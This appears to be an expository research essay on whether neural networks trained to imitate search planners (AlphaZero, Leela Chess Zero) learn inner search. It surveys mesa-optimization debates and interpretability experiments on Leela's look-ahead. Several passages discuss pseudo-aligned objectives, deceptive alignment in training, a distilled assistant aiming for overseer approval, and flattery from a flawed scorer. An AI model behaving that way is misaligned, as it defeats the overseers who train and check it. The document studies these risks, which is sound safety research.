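If a network does learn to search, its aim may differ from what its designers intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It could learn to look for doors or for red things and score the same in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate skilfully to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective only on the training data.

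This ambiguity remains when a network is trained to copy a planner. A planner that aims for doors and one that aims for red things would take the same routes through the training mazes, so a network trained on those routes cannot distinguish between the two planners.

In distillation, the base objective is to match the search rather than to win. A policy that searched for winning moves would therefore share the planner's aim but not its own training objective. Where the search makes a predictable mistake, training rewards the policy for repeating it, while a policy that aimed to win would have a reason to avoid it.

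### Heuristics and the hash game

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The reader who questioned the toy model doubted this too, because a network with unlimited memory could store the best move for every position. Hubinger and colleagues responded by adding a note that they were assuming reasonable limits on computation. The reader also pointed out that AlphaZero's search works partly because the program knows the rules exactly. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, reached a high level without this kind of tree search.

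The author who replied believed that AlphaZero without its search plays chess at about the level of an International Master, one title below grandmaster. The author suspected that the network already does some searching and would have to do more to play as well as AlphaZero does with search. The reader thought that heuristics alone could be enough for any level of play, and expected that even if the current network does search, a larger one trained the same way would not.

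Another participant offered a game in which heuristics seem useless. On each turn, a player adds the letter A or B to a string, and the game replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, the 256-bit output of a standard scrambling function. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit is 1. Changing one letter changes the hash unpredictably, so no known pattern connects a move to the result.

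In this form the game always starts from an empty string, which leaves only 1,023 positions that require a move, few enough for a network to memorize. The participant also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string and has far too many positions to memorize. A tiny search plays this version almost perfectly. Choosing letters at random wins half the time, computing both possible results of the last turn wins 75 percent of the time, and computing all eight results of the last three turns, which takes 14 uses of the function, wins 255 times in 256.

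The example gives less support to the claim that networks learn to search. SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 successive rounds, so looking three turns ahead takes at least 192 rounds. A network with a few dozen layers probably could not compute even one hash in a forward pass, let alone compare eight results. If engineers distilled a perfect player of this game, the resulting policy would probably win about half its games. The game therefore shows that some searches are hard to replace with heuristics, but a network may be unable to perform those searches either.

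The reader replied that the claim about heuristics covered only "realistic" tasks, and admitted to having no definition of these yet. Games with a known solution may be a fairer test. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces from a chocolate bar, and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. Every Chomp position has an exact value, called a Grundy number, which can be calculated from the values of the positions reachable from it. AlphaZero learned to play both games strongly, but Kong and colleagues stress that strong play need not be perfect. A program can choose well in most positions without having learned the calculation that gives the right move in all of them.

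### The cost of searching in a fixed budget

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) disputes the compression argument. The shortest program for a task is often extremely wasteful. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. It is one of the shortest sorting procedures to describe, but 20 items have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders.

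Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Engineers fix the network's size beforehand, and a network with a shorter description does not run any faster. Vendrov imagines a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory, which allows 5 billion operations per decision. If the network compared 100 plans, it could use only 50 million operations on each. Using all 5 billion to judge the situation directly might well give a better answer.

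Vendrov allows an exception for tasks with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as mazes that change at random. An inner search might be worth the extra computation there. The argument also does not rule out other kinds of goal-directed behaviour. A thermostat, for example, compares the present temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference, without evaluating any alternatives.

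Two days later, John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) defended the idea that trained networks will search. Wentworth agreed that generating many complete plans and discarding most of them would take too much computation. A more efficient search would start with a rough solution, turn the gaps into smaller problems and solve those in the same way, using heuristics that work for many different goals. It would need far fewer operations than Vendrov's comparison of whole plans.

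Defenders of the compression argument also answer the point that gradient descent does not reward brevity. They argue that a compact algorithm uses only some of the weights and leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one. Vendrov replied that simple behaviour need not have a short description in this sense. A large table of random numbers, for example, almost never has a description shorter than the table itself.

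So the disagreement depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions compared with low use of computation. None of the participants measured this. Vendrov's side has a modest advantage because a distilled policy's computation is certainly limited, while the pressure towards short descriptions is a conjecture. But his argument counts against large searches more than small ones. A network could consider two or three continuations in a difficult position and rely on heuristics for everything else.

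### Misgeneralizing like a search

In the discussion below his post, Vendrov said he thought AlphaStar was very unlikely to be comparing many possibilities. He expected that AlphaZero's policy network did not search either, but since it had learned to imitate the results of a search, he wondered whether it might misgeneralize in similar ways. His opponent replied that the policy network "definitely performs search" and was perhaps the clearest example among the systems of the time.

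Vendrov and Wentworth then traced much of their disagreement to their definitions of "search". Vendrov had meant a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. Wentworth uses the word for any method that accepts a wide range of problems and returns solutions that score well, however it finds them. *Searching for Search* (2022) concedes that people don't really know what "search" includes beyond familiar examples.

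Vendrov eventually adopted a looser definition, under which a system searches if it behaves as though it were comparing solutions, especially on inputs unlike its training data. Under this definition, AlphaZero's policy network would count as searching if it misgeneralized like a search, whatever happened inside it. Hubinger and colleagues could not accept that, because their definition depends only on internal structure.

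A network trained to imitate a search could cause some of the same harms without searching, as when the delivery robot crosses the seedlings by following a crude rule. The same rule could also send the robot into a dead end that the planner would have rejected. The network would have inherited a harmful tendency without the calculation that sometimes restrained it.

*Clarifying mesa optimization*, a post from the winter 2022 cohort of a research training programme, takes a position between the two camps. It compares the network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster relies on intuition formed partly by years of slow calculation, but may still calculate a step or two. The post predicts that a network will similarly mix heuristics with fragments of search, and that more of these fragments will gradually appear as networks become more powerful.

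The post's main reason is the network's structure. A tree search repeats one procedure many times, but a network without loops would need a separate copy in every layer that used it, which would be a poor use of limited space. The network can still pass a description of the position from layer to layer, so one layer could represent a possible move and a later one could evaluate it.

*clarifying mesa optimization* also cites AlphaGo Zero's rating of 3,055 without search and places it above the best human players. But the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016 was rated 3,739 on the same scale. By the Elo formula, a four-to-one result implies a gap of about 240 points, which would put Lee at roughly 3,500, so the network alone was probably weaker than the best professionals. In any case, as the post says, strong play without search could come either from simulating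 moves or from very good heuristics.

### Does an outer search make an inner one unnecessary?

AlphaGo Zero already has a search around its network. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such hard-coded optimization could reduce the benefit of learning another search inside the network. In the discussion of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one participant added that a built-in search gives programmers more control because they can find the part that represents the objective and try to correct it, whereas in a learned search they might not know which weights to look at.

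This argument is reasonable for systems in which training scores the network and the search together, but AlphaGo Zero's training scores how well the network alone predicts the search's results. A little internal look-ahead would reduce the loss if it helped the network predict that move A has a strong reply, even though an outer search is available during play.

Training puts similar pressure on the value output, which has to predict who will win a game in which both sides search. Working out a short continuation could make that prediction more accurate. An outer search may still make inner search less likely indirectly, because engineers who can rely on the outer search may settle for a smaller network with less capacity for inner search.

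### Millidge's case for amortized agents

If distilled policies consist mostly of heuristics, they might be safer than planners. Beren Millidge argued in 2022 that amortized and direct optimizers probably have very different safety properties. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can behave in ways unrelated to its earlier behaviour. Given enough time, a chess search can find arbitrarily good moves from the rules alone, while an amortized player has to learn from millions of games.

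An amortized agent's behaviour in a new situation depends on how its network generalizes from the data. Millidge therefore expected the agent to stay close to what it had done before, with fewer sudden jumps in ability from small amounts of new data. If the data make harmful actions very unlikely, a better network should reproduce that low probability more accurately, so additional computing power could improve safety. The main danger would be misgeneralization, where the network gives a harmful action more probability than the data warrant. Designing the data would then matter as well as designing the reward.

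One of his examples shows how strict he means this limit to be. Somebody might ask a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. No such book exists in the training data, so a network that modelled the data perfectly would write what people today imagine the textbook would contain. Training the network to model the data more accurately would not bring its output any closer to the real one.

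Some replies questioned whether amortized agents would remain amortized. Millidge had acknowledged that a network might learn direct optimization because it is the best way to solve some problems. He thought the fixed length of a forward pass and the absence of loops made a powerful inner optimizer difficult, though he was uncertain. A critic answered that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that networks without loops can compute a very large range of things.

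Another objection was that people can learn little about a network's safety from its description as a model of its data. If a complete record of a superintelligent system's actions existed, a network could learn to copy them. Its behaviour would stay near the data, and it would be as dangerous as the original system. The safety of a policy distilled from a planner therefore depends on what the planner did and on how well people can check it.

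### Data that change every round

Expert iteration raises a more specific problem for Millidge's argument. One reply pointed out that engineers can use extra computing power to generate more data rather than to model existing data more accurately. If a search finds a harmful solution that then enters the dataset, an amortized agent will learn to produce it.

The effect can accumulate even if the network copies its data perfectly in every round. Suppose the first policy uses some unwanted strategy with probability $q_0$, and each round of search triples the odds of using it because it wins more often. After $k$ rounds,

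$$\frac{q_k}{1-q_k} = 3^k\,\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}$$

If $q_0$ is 1 in 10,000, the probability is still only 2.4 percent after five rounds, but about 86 percent after ten. The last network behaves almost nothing like the first, even though each network matched its training data.

The constant factor of three is a simplification, but AlphaGo Zero's training has the same structure. The compromise with the current network that Grill and colleagues described limits the change within one round. In the next round, the compromise is with the new network, and nothing ties the search to the original one. Knowing that each network would stay close to its training data would not have helped anyone looking at AlphaGo Zero's first random games predict the new variations it eventually preferred.

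Engineers could check each round's data before training on it. The same critic doubted that this would be any easier than removing unwanted plans from a search. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run produced about 29 million games, and the training examples leave out the search trees. An inspector would have more to check than a user looking at a single search tree, and less explanation for each choice.

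A narrower version of Millidge's claim still holds. Once training ends, the policy has a fixed amount of computation for each move, so its owner can't make it discover new strategies by giving it more time. This distinguishes it from a planner, but the difference disappears if the owner resumes training or puts the policy back inside a search. The prediction of fewer sudden jumps is also less reliable during training, because in the example above a strategy could go from rare to dominant in five rounds.

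A flawed score can cause similar problems whether or not a system searches when it is used. Developers can improve a language model's answers by generating many and returning the one that a second model scores highest, or by training the language model to produce high-scoring answers at the first attempt. The trained version needs much less computation to run, but if the scoring model scores flattering answers too highly, both methods will make the answers more flattering.

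### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed iterated amplification, a method that depends on distillation preserving good behaviour. A person works with several copies of an AI assistant to answer questions that are too hard for any of them alone. To check a long contract, for example, the person could give each clause to a different copy, ask others to look for conflicts between clauses, and combine the results. Training then teaches a new assistant to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person works with copies of the new assistant and can handle harder questions.

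Christiano saw AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for this loop. The person and the copies correspond to the search, and the new assistant corresponds to the policy. He hoped that if the current assistant behaves well and a person directs how its copies work together, the combined system will behave well too, and that the new assistant will learn this good behaviour along with the skill.

The comparison with Go is imperfect because AlphaGo Zero's value output learns from the actual winner of each game, which provides some protection against errors that lose games. A question about a contract often has no such result. If the assistant learns a subtle error, its copies will carry that error into the next round's answers, and only the person's judgement and the comparison of different copies can reveal it.

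The main objection is that the distilled assistant may learn a different aim, such as giving answers that the person will approve of rather than correct ones. Both aims produce the same answers as long as the person is never fooled. Hubinger and colleagues describe a more serious possibility called deceptive alignment, in which a capable mesa-optimizer behaves well during training without having the aim that training was meant to teach it. Matching the supervised system's answers would not rule this out. Christiano has suggested deliberately searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour and developing tools to examine the network's internals.

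A comment on Vendrov's post raises the further possibility that the method used to amplify a model, whether a tree search or a team of copies, affects the distilled model's behaviour far from its training data even if it makes no visible difference near that data. But any such effect would have to come through the training targets, because a network could not learn the difference between two methods that produced identical targets in identical situations.

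Christiano's hope and the fear about distilled planners therefore both depend on whether a network trained to copy actions also acquires the aim behind them. If it reliably does, a supervised system can pass on good aims and a badly designed planner can pass on harmful ones. If copying often leaves the aim undetermined, distilling a dangerous planner might produce something less dangerous, but distilling a trustworthy system would also give less assurance about the result.

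### What the arguments predict

These positions lead to different expectations about what researchers will find when they open up a trained network.

| View | What the network should contain | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Inner search, as Hubinger and colleagues describe it | Several possible futures and a score that ranks them | Blocking information about future moves makes no difference to play |
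| Heuristics suffice | Patterns in the present position that lead directly to a move | Altering a represented future move changes the present choice |
| Inner search is wasteful, as Vendrov argues | Little comparison of candidates, except in tasks such as random mazes | Extensive comparison in a game with many regularities |
| A mixture, as in *clarifying mesa optimization* | Fragments of look-ahead that differ between kinds of position | One general procedure that the network uses everywhere |

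*clarifying mesa optimization* predicts that networks trained on mazes, chess, or the knapsack problem (finding the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit) will not rediscover the standard exact methods. It also predicts that a general language model will use different internal machinery for chess and Go, even though one tree search could handle both games.

Researchers could also test the two views by training networks of several sizes on the same targets and measuring how much each network depends on information about future moves. The author who defended inner search expected a network to search more as it approaches the strength of the full program, while the reader who favoured heuristics expected a sufficiently large network to do without search.

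Finding a future move represented inside a network would be evidence against pure pattern recognition, but it would not be enough to show a search, because the network might follow one promising line without comparing it with others. To show comparison, researchers would need evidence that the network represents an alternative line, evaluates it, and changes its choice when they alter that evaluation. They can run this kind of test on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained in the style of AlphaZero, whose network learned from a search. They can also run it on an agent for the puzzle game Sokoban that had no planner to copy.

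## Leela Chess Zero: future moves represented inside one forward pass

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with tree search. To find out what the network does by itself, researchers switch off the search and study single forward passes.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the strongest network that Leela's developers officially supported when the project began. The network learned from records of searches guided by an earlier Leela network, and its policy was trained to match the searches' visit counts, as in AlphaGo Zero, so it is a case of search distillation. A similar but slightly smaller Leela network, playing without search, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, which is far above most amateurs but below the best human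 players.

The network is a transformer with 109 million weights and 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads. Its input is divided into 64 parts, one for each square of the board. It scores each move using only its final representations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes the design of Leela's newer networks, explains that squares have fixed relationships that a network can easily learn. Dividing the input by square also helps researchers, because if the network represents a future rook move to h4, the activations on h4 are an obvious place to look.

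### Finding positions that need look-ahead

Even strong human players choose many moves without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. They number the moves so that the first is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's follow-up.

They used a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 weights, to help filter the puzzles. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions.

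- The weak network gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at most 10 percent.
- The full network gave each of those moves at least 50 percent.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so there was one fairly obvious future to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 percent of the original set, and many involve sacrifices. In 83 percent of them, compared with 47 percent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there.

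Activation patching also needs a second version of each position, from which to copy activations. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept changes that cut the full network's probability for the winning move to below 10 percent while barely affecting the weak network's, then chose the one that altered the weak network's move probabilities least. A pawn that attacked the landing square would have affected both networks. The chosen change spoils the winning line in a subtler way that affects only the stronger network's choice.

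### One puzzle, layer by layer

In one of the puzzles, White's only winning move is knight to g6, which checks the black king on h8. Black has to capture the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the file in front of the king. White then checkmates by moving the rook from d4 to h4. Without the rook move, White would have lost a knight for nothing.

The altered version differs on h6, which lies between h4 and the king, so a piece there would block the rook's attack. Jenner and colleagues copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run and measured how much less the network favoured the knight move.

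In the early layers, h6 mattered most, as expected, since the two inputs differ there. In the late layers, g6 mattered most, because the network computes the knight move's final score partly from that square. In the middle layers, h4 mattered most, even though the two inputs are the same there and the network does not use h4 directly to compute the knight move's final score.

The same pattern appeared across the whole set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect in log-odds, which for a move with probability $p$ are

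$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13. Patching the most influential other square lowered them by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37. This is a demanding comparison, because that square was picked separately for every puzzle from the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves.

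The effect is not consistent, however. Erik Jenner said in *38.3*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk (Filan, 2024), that some puzzles showed no effect even after the filtering. Effects were also weaker where the first two moves landed on different squares. The landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable importance. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been too obvious, or that hiding the opponent's best reply would not make the network rate the first move lower.

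### How the information travels

For the rook move to influence the knight move, information has to get from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, and L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. Each of a head's 4,096 attention entries controls how much information passes between one ordered pair of squares. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 was from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

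Setting this one entry to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the other 4,095 entries in the head to zero had a much smaller effect, except in puzzles where the first two moves landed on different squares. The other entries mattered more in those puzzles, and the head may have a different function there.

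Other heads connect squares according to how the pieces move. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. They suspected that these heads help work out the consequences of a future move, such as what a rook would attack from h4.

To test this, they used puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move. In the heads for the piece that makes the third move, they blocked information flowing out of the square where that piece lands, except to the square it came from. The network could still represent the third move but not what would follow from it. In 60 percent of these puzzles, the log-odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or for a random square, made little difference.

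### Reading the third move with a probe

These interventions show that certain squares matter, but not that the activations specify a particular future move. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe that takes the first move's landing square $t_1$ and predicts the third move's landing square $t_3$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \frac{\exp\left(h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1}\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(h_{y'}^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1}\right)}$$

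Here $h_y$ is the network's representation of square $y$ after a given layer, and $U$ and $V$ are the probe's learned matrices. The formula compares the first landing square's representation with those of all 64 squares, as an attention head does. In the example, the probe receives g6 and should give h4 the highest probability.

The probe learned from 70 percent of the puzzles. On the rest, it found the right square 92 percent of the time using the activations after layer 12. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights was right only 15 percent of the time, so the trained network must have done most of the computation needed to find the square.

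The 92 percent applies only to puzzles the network solves. Jenner and colleagues excluded the others because there are many possible wrong lines and they would not have known which one to look for. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well a probe would reveal the line behind a bad move, the case where an inspector would need the probe most.

No one has used this probe to control the network. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's pattern from the activations often harmed the network's play, but random changes could do as much harm. The team had no experiment in which adding a pattern made the network choose a different move.

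### A calculation or a stored pattern?

In a post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner discusses the project's aims and limits. A commenter objected that the network might recognize patterns several moves long without looking ahead. For example, it could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece controls g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn exceptions, such as when a black knight on g2 guards h4, or when a black bishop on d2 can retreat to h6 and block the check.

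A network relying on patterns would also need information about h4, so interfering with h4 would harm its choice in the same way. According to the commenter, the two kinds of network would differ in unfamiliar positions. Suppose a bishop could block the mate, but no training position had contained such a bishop. The network relying on patterns would still play the knight move, while one that looked ahead would find the bishop move and reject the combination.

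Jenner replied that the two are ends of a continuous range. A network might have learned the combination only for these exact squares, for any rook mate on the h-file, or for rook mates in general. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads function similarly in very different positions.

The commenter proposed a better test, in which researchers would train a network to choose moves and to predict whether there is a forced mate, but leave one type of combination out of the mate-prediction examples only. If the network looked ahead, it could still predict the mate by following its own moves to the end. Jenner expected this to work for a narrow type of combination and was unsure about broader ones.

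The patching and probing results are strong evidence that information about a specific future move affects the present choice, which is the definition of learned look-ahead used here. Because of the objection, they are much weaker evidence for a general procedure that would work on combinations unlike any in training.

### Seven moves deep and two lines wide

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to longer lines on the same network. He used the original puzzles for lines of up to five moves and collected 2,200 more with seven-move lines. Both sides' moves count, so the seventh move is the player's third after the one being chosen.

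Patching the fifth move's landing square usually had some effect, but the size of the effect depended on the order in which the players used the squares. The effect was strong when the opponent had just captured on the square the player last moved to and the player then moved somewhere new, and very weak when the player moved to the square the opponent had just used, as in a recapture. The same pattern held for the third move and partly for the seventh. Cruz concluded that the network probably uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances ahead.

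The seventh move seems close to the limit of the network's lookahead. Patching its square had a small effect, and a probe predicted the move only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one. Cruz also had to relax the filters to find enough seven-move puzzles, so that set contains easier first moves. Saying that the network "looks seven moves ahead" would therefore exaggerate the result.

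Cruz's probes could also decode the opponent's replies, even though patching the squares of those moves had little effect. L12H12 was most important in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in lines that did not. This difference fits the prediction in *clarifying mesa optimization* that a network would contain different fragments of look-ahead for different kinds of position.

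Cruz then tested whether the network represents more than one line of play. Only 609 of four million puzzles met the criteria. The network had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent and predict how each line continued with fairly high confidence, and the important squares of the two lines could not overlap. Patching the square of one line's third move, which disturbed the follow-up that made its first move attractive, often raised the odds of the other line's first move.

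Jenner had tried a related experiment on a few hand-made puzzles with two ways to start a winning combination. He told Filan that the network still rated the position as winning when he interfered with either first move, but not when he interfered with both. This would make sense if the evaluation depended on the better of the two options. He never tested the effect systematically or published it.

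Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. L12H12 carried information about winning lines that the network did not choose. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines how other influences override look-ahead in the same network.

### Tracing a whole decision

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to trace the computation without choosing the relevant ideas beforehand, whereas Jenner and Cruz knew which future moves to look for. They studied BT4, a newer Leela network that also has 15 layers. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) matches it to a model with 191 million weights. Without search, BT4 solved 99.6 percent of mate-in-one puzzles, 89.0 percent of mates in three and 70.7 percent of mates in five.

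A single unit in such a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues trained simpler substitutes for the two parts of each layer. Transcoders imitate the part that processes each square separately, and Lorsas imitate the attention heads. Each substitute has 16,384 features, but only 30 can be active on any one square, which encourages each feature to represent something specific.

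They interpreted features by finding the squares that activated them most strongly, then checked some of these interpretations against written rules. One feature was active only on the opponent's knights. Another seemed to mark squares where the player's queen or rook could give checkmate, but only 64.5 percent of its activations fitted the rule.

To find out what a feature does, they changed the activations in its layer:

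$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\, a\, W$$

Here $h$ is the original activations, $a$ is how active the feature is, $W$ is the pattern it adds and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the feature's contribution. Lin and colleagues used three steps to build what they call a reasoning pathway for a move.

1. They removed each active feature in turn and recorded how the probability of the move changed.
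2. They kept the most influential features, 200 of them in their main example.
3. They removed each of these again to see which later features changed, and linked the pairs with a large enough effect.

In the main example, White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent, less than the 35.8 percent it gave a pawn capture on g7. The pathway for the queen move included features that carried information from White's bishop on d3 to h7, where the bishop protects the queen. Blocking that transfer in three features lowered the queen move's probability to 23.4 percent, and subtracting the features at double strength lowered it to 0.7 percent.

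Another feature marked squares that Black's rook defends, and it was not active on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation there, as if the rook defended h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3 percent. The bishop and rook results show that the network uses sensible tactical information and that researchers can predictably change its choice of move.

Lin and colleagues also looked for the cause of the hesitation. Removing White's pawn on g2 raised the probability of the checkmate to 91.7 percent, and removing the feature that detects this pawn raised it to 90.6 percent. They propose that the pawn makes the network treat White's queen as protected and the position as secure, so that it favours a cautious move. But reducing a feature linked to the queen's protection raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, so most of the pawn feature's effect must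 come through some other route.

### Separate calculations for separate moves

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for the network's top two moves in many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both sets. This overlap averaged 7.05 percent, which corresponds to about 13 shared features out of 100, and was 1.63 percent in positions where the network strongly favoured one move. In those positions, removing a feature from one pathway had a large effect on later features in that pathway and very little effect on those in the other.

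The network thus seems to compute its candidate moves largely in parallel and through separate mechanisms. This is partly by design, since each move's score depends on the squares where that move starts and ends. In the deeper layers, the influential features are concentrated on those squares.

Lin and colleagues also traced the puzzle in which White sacrifices a knight on g6. Features for the pawn's control of g6 and a group of features for a rook attack from h4 were active together, and information from h4 then reached g6. Lin and colleagues used a different network and method from Jenner and colleagues, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was an accident of the choice of probe and patches.

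### Representing a line and searching a tree

A tree search weighs several replies to each move rather than following only one promising line. Jenner and colleagues could not test whether the network does this, because they had selected puzzles with one obvious reply, and they claim only that it looks ahead. Jenner points out in the post that a network might examine a single line and, if it looked bad, fall back on a safe move without calculating any alternative.

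Cruz's results go further and suggest that the network represents continuations for two candidate moves. But the network's probabilities have to add up to 1, so lowering one move's score automatically raises the probabilities of the others. The test therefore shows that each move's score depends partly on its own continuation, but not that the network compares the continuations directly or works through the opponent's options.

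A tree search passes results back one move at a time, but Cruz found that L12H12 sometimes carries information straight from the fifth move's square to the first move's square, and in certain puzzles to the third's as well. This shortcut suits a network with only 15 layers and can work well when the replies are forced.

This makes it unlikely that the network has inherited the planner's whole procedure. But it has learned more than which moves the search preferred, because in difficult positions it represents and relies on some follow-up moves, which its training targets did not contain. Jenner and colleagues did not compare it with a similar network trained in another way, so their experiments do not show whether it learned this because its targets came from a search.

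### How much an inspector can read

A saved search tree records every future the search examined, although in Leela the tree's values come from the network. The methods for studying the network itself give only a partial picture. A probe finds only the kind of information its designers trained it to find. Lin and colleagues' substitutes reproduce the original layers imperfectly, and some features remain uninterpretable. Language models could not label the features reliably, so the work still depends on people who understand both chess and the methods. When these methods find no sign of a particular plan in a pathway, the plan may be absent or the methods may have missed it.

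Chess is also unusually well suited to this research. The rules define every possible continuation, and stronger engines can supply the correct line. A commenter on Jenner's post hoped that similar methods could reveal what a more capable AI system was planning. Jenner replied that in realistic settings, researchers might not have a single example in which they knew for certain why a system had acted.

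He also doubted that Leela contains a compact representation of its goal, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires. He did not think his team's results would have revealed whether the network was pursuing winning itself or something that merely correlated with it. He was fairly optimistic that researchers could eventually answer that question for Leela, but only with much more work.

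## Leela Chess Zero: winning moves computed and then rejected

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead on puzzles that the Leela network solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), by Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, studies the same network on puzzles it gets wrong. In thousands of these, a middle layer favours the winning move but the final output favours a different one.

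### Reading a move from every layer

The network normally gives its move probabilities only after the last of its 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. Researchers can read them earlier with the logit lens. Each layer adds an update to the description of every square. To see what the network would play without the updates from layers 9 to 14, for example, researchers set those updates to zero and pass the unfinished description to the part of the network that scores moves. Leela also rescales the description after every update, which the standard lens does not account for, so Sandmann and colleagues kept the later rescaling and removed only the updates.

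The scoring part never receives unfinished descriptions in normal use, so these readings could be meaningless. To check, Sandmann and colleagues had the readings play chess against one another. The reading taken before the first layer had an Elo rating of 351. The rating rose with every layer, to 993 at layer 5, 1,082 at layer 10 and 1,670 at layer 13, and the full network reached 2,268. The early readings therefore play weakly but not at random, and the last layer alone adds about 600 points.

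The top-ranked move can change several times from layer to layer. In one puzzle, a knight sacrifice leads to mate in two. The first few layers rank captures highest, layers 9 and 10 favor a queen check that simply loses the queen, and layer 12 ranks a rook move first. The sacrifice has a probability of 49 percent at layer 13 and 88 percent in the final output.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They filtered about 900,000 Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did. They also required the full network to give more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier ones had been played, because a cautious move would be sensible for a player who could start a combination but not finish it. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles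 and 23,601 solved ones that passed the same filters.

In one of them, Black is losing badly but can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The capture is the top choice at every layer from 0 to 13. Its probability reaches 88.3 percent at layer 12, then falls to 30.6 percent at layer 13 and 5.8 percent in the final output, where the top choice is a losing queen retreat to c8.

The other forgotten puzzles show a similar pattern. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of them, and most of the correct first moves are checks or captures. In 68.3 percent, the network chooses a quiet move instead. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6 percent, and about half of those are mates in two.

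In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. In the example, it gives Black a 99.8 percent chance after the queen capture and 0.3 percent after the retreat.

However, this comparison requires a separate forward pass for each resulting position, so it is a very small search. At the puzzle position, the value output gives an average winning chance of only 21.6 percent, which rises to 75.6 percent after the correct move. In the example, the chance before the capture is 1.4 percent. The network gives the winning move a high score partway through the forward pass and lowers that score before the end, but its value output mostly misses the win, so the network is not recognizing a won position and then rejecting the win.

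### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' main experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether the look-ahead had failed there. Patching the landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect on the first move. Cutting the connection between the landing squares of the two moves in attention head L12H12 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, as it had in solved ones. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. These experiments do not show what the network expected after its own, worse move.

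In the example, the probability of the queen capture jumps from 60 to 88 percent at layer 12, which contains L12H12. Cutting the connection reduces the capture's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent, so look-ahead was still supporting the right move, but not strongly enough.

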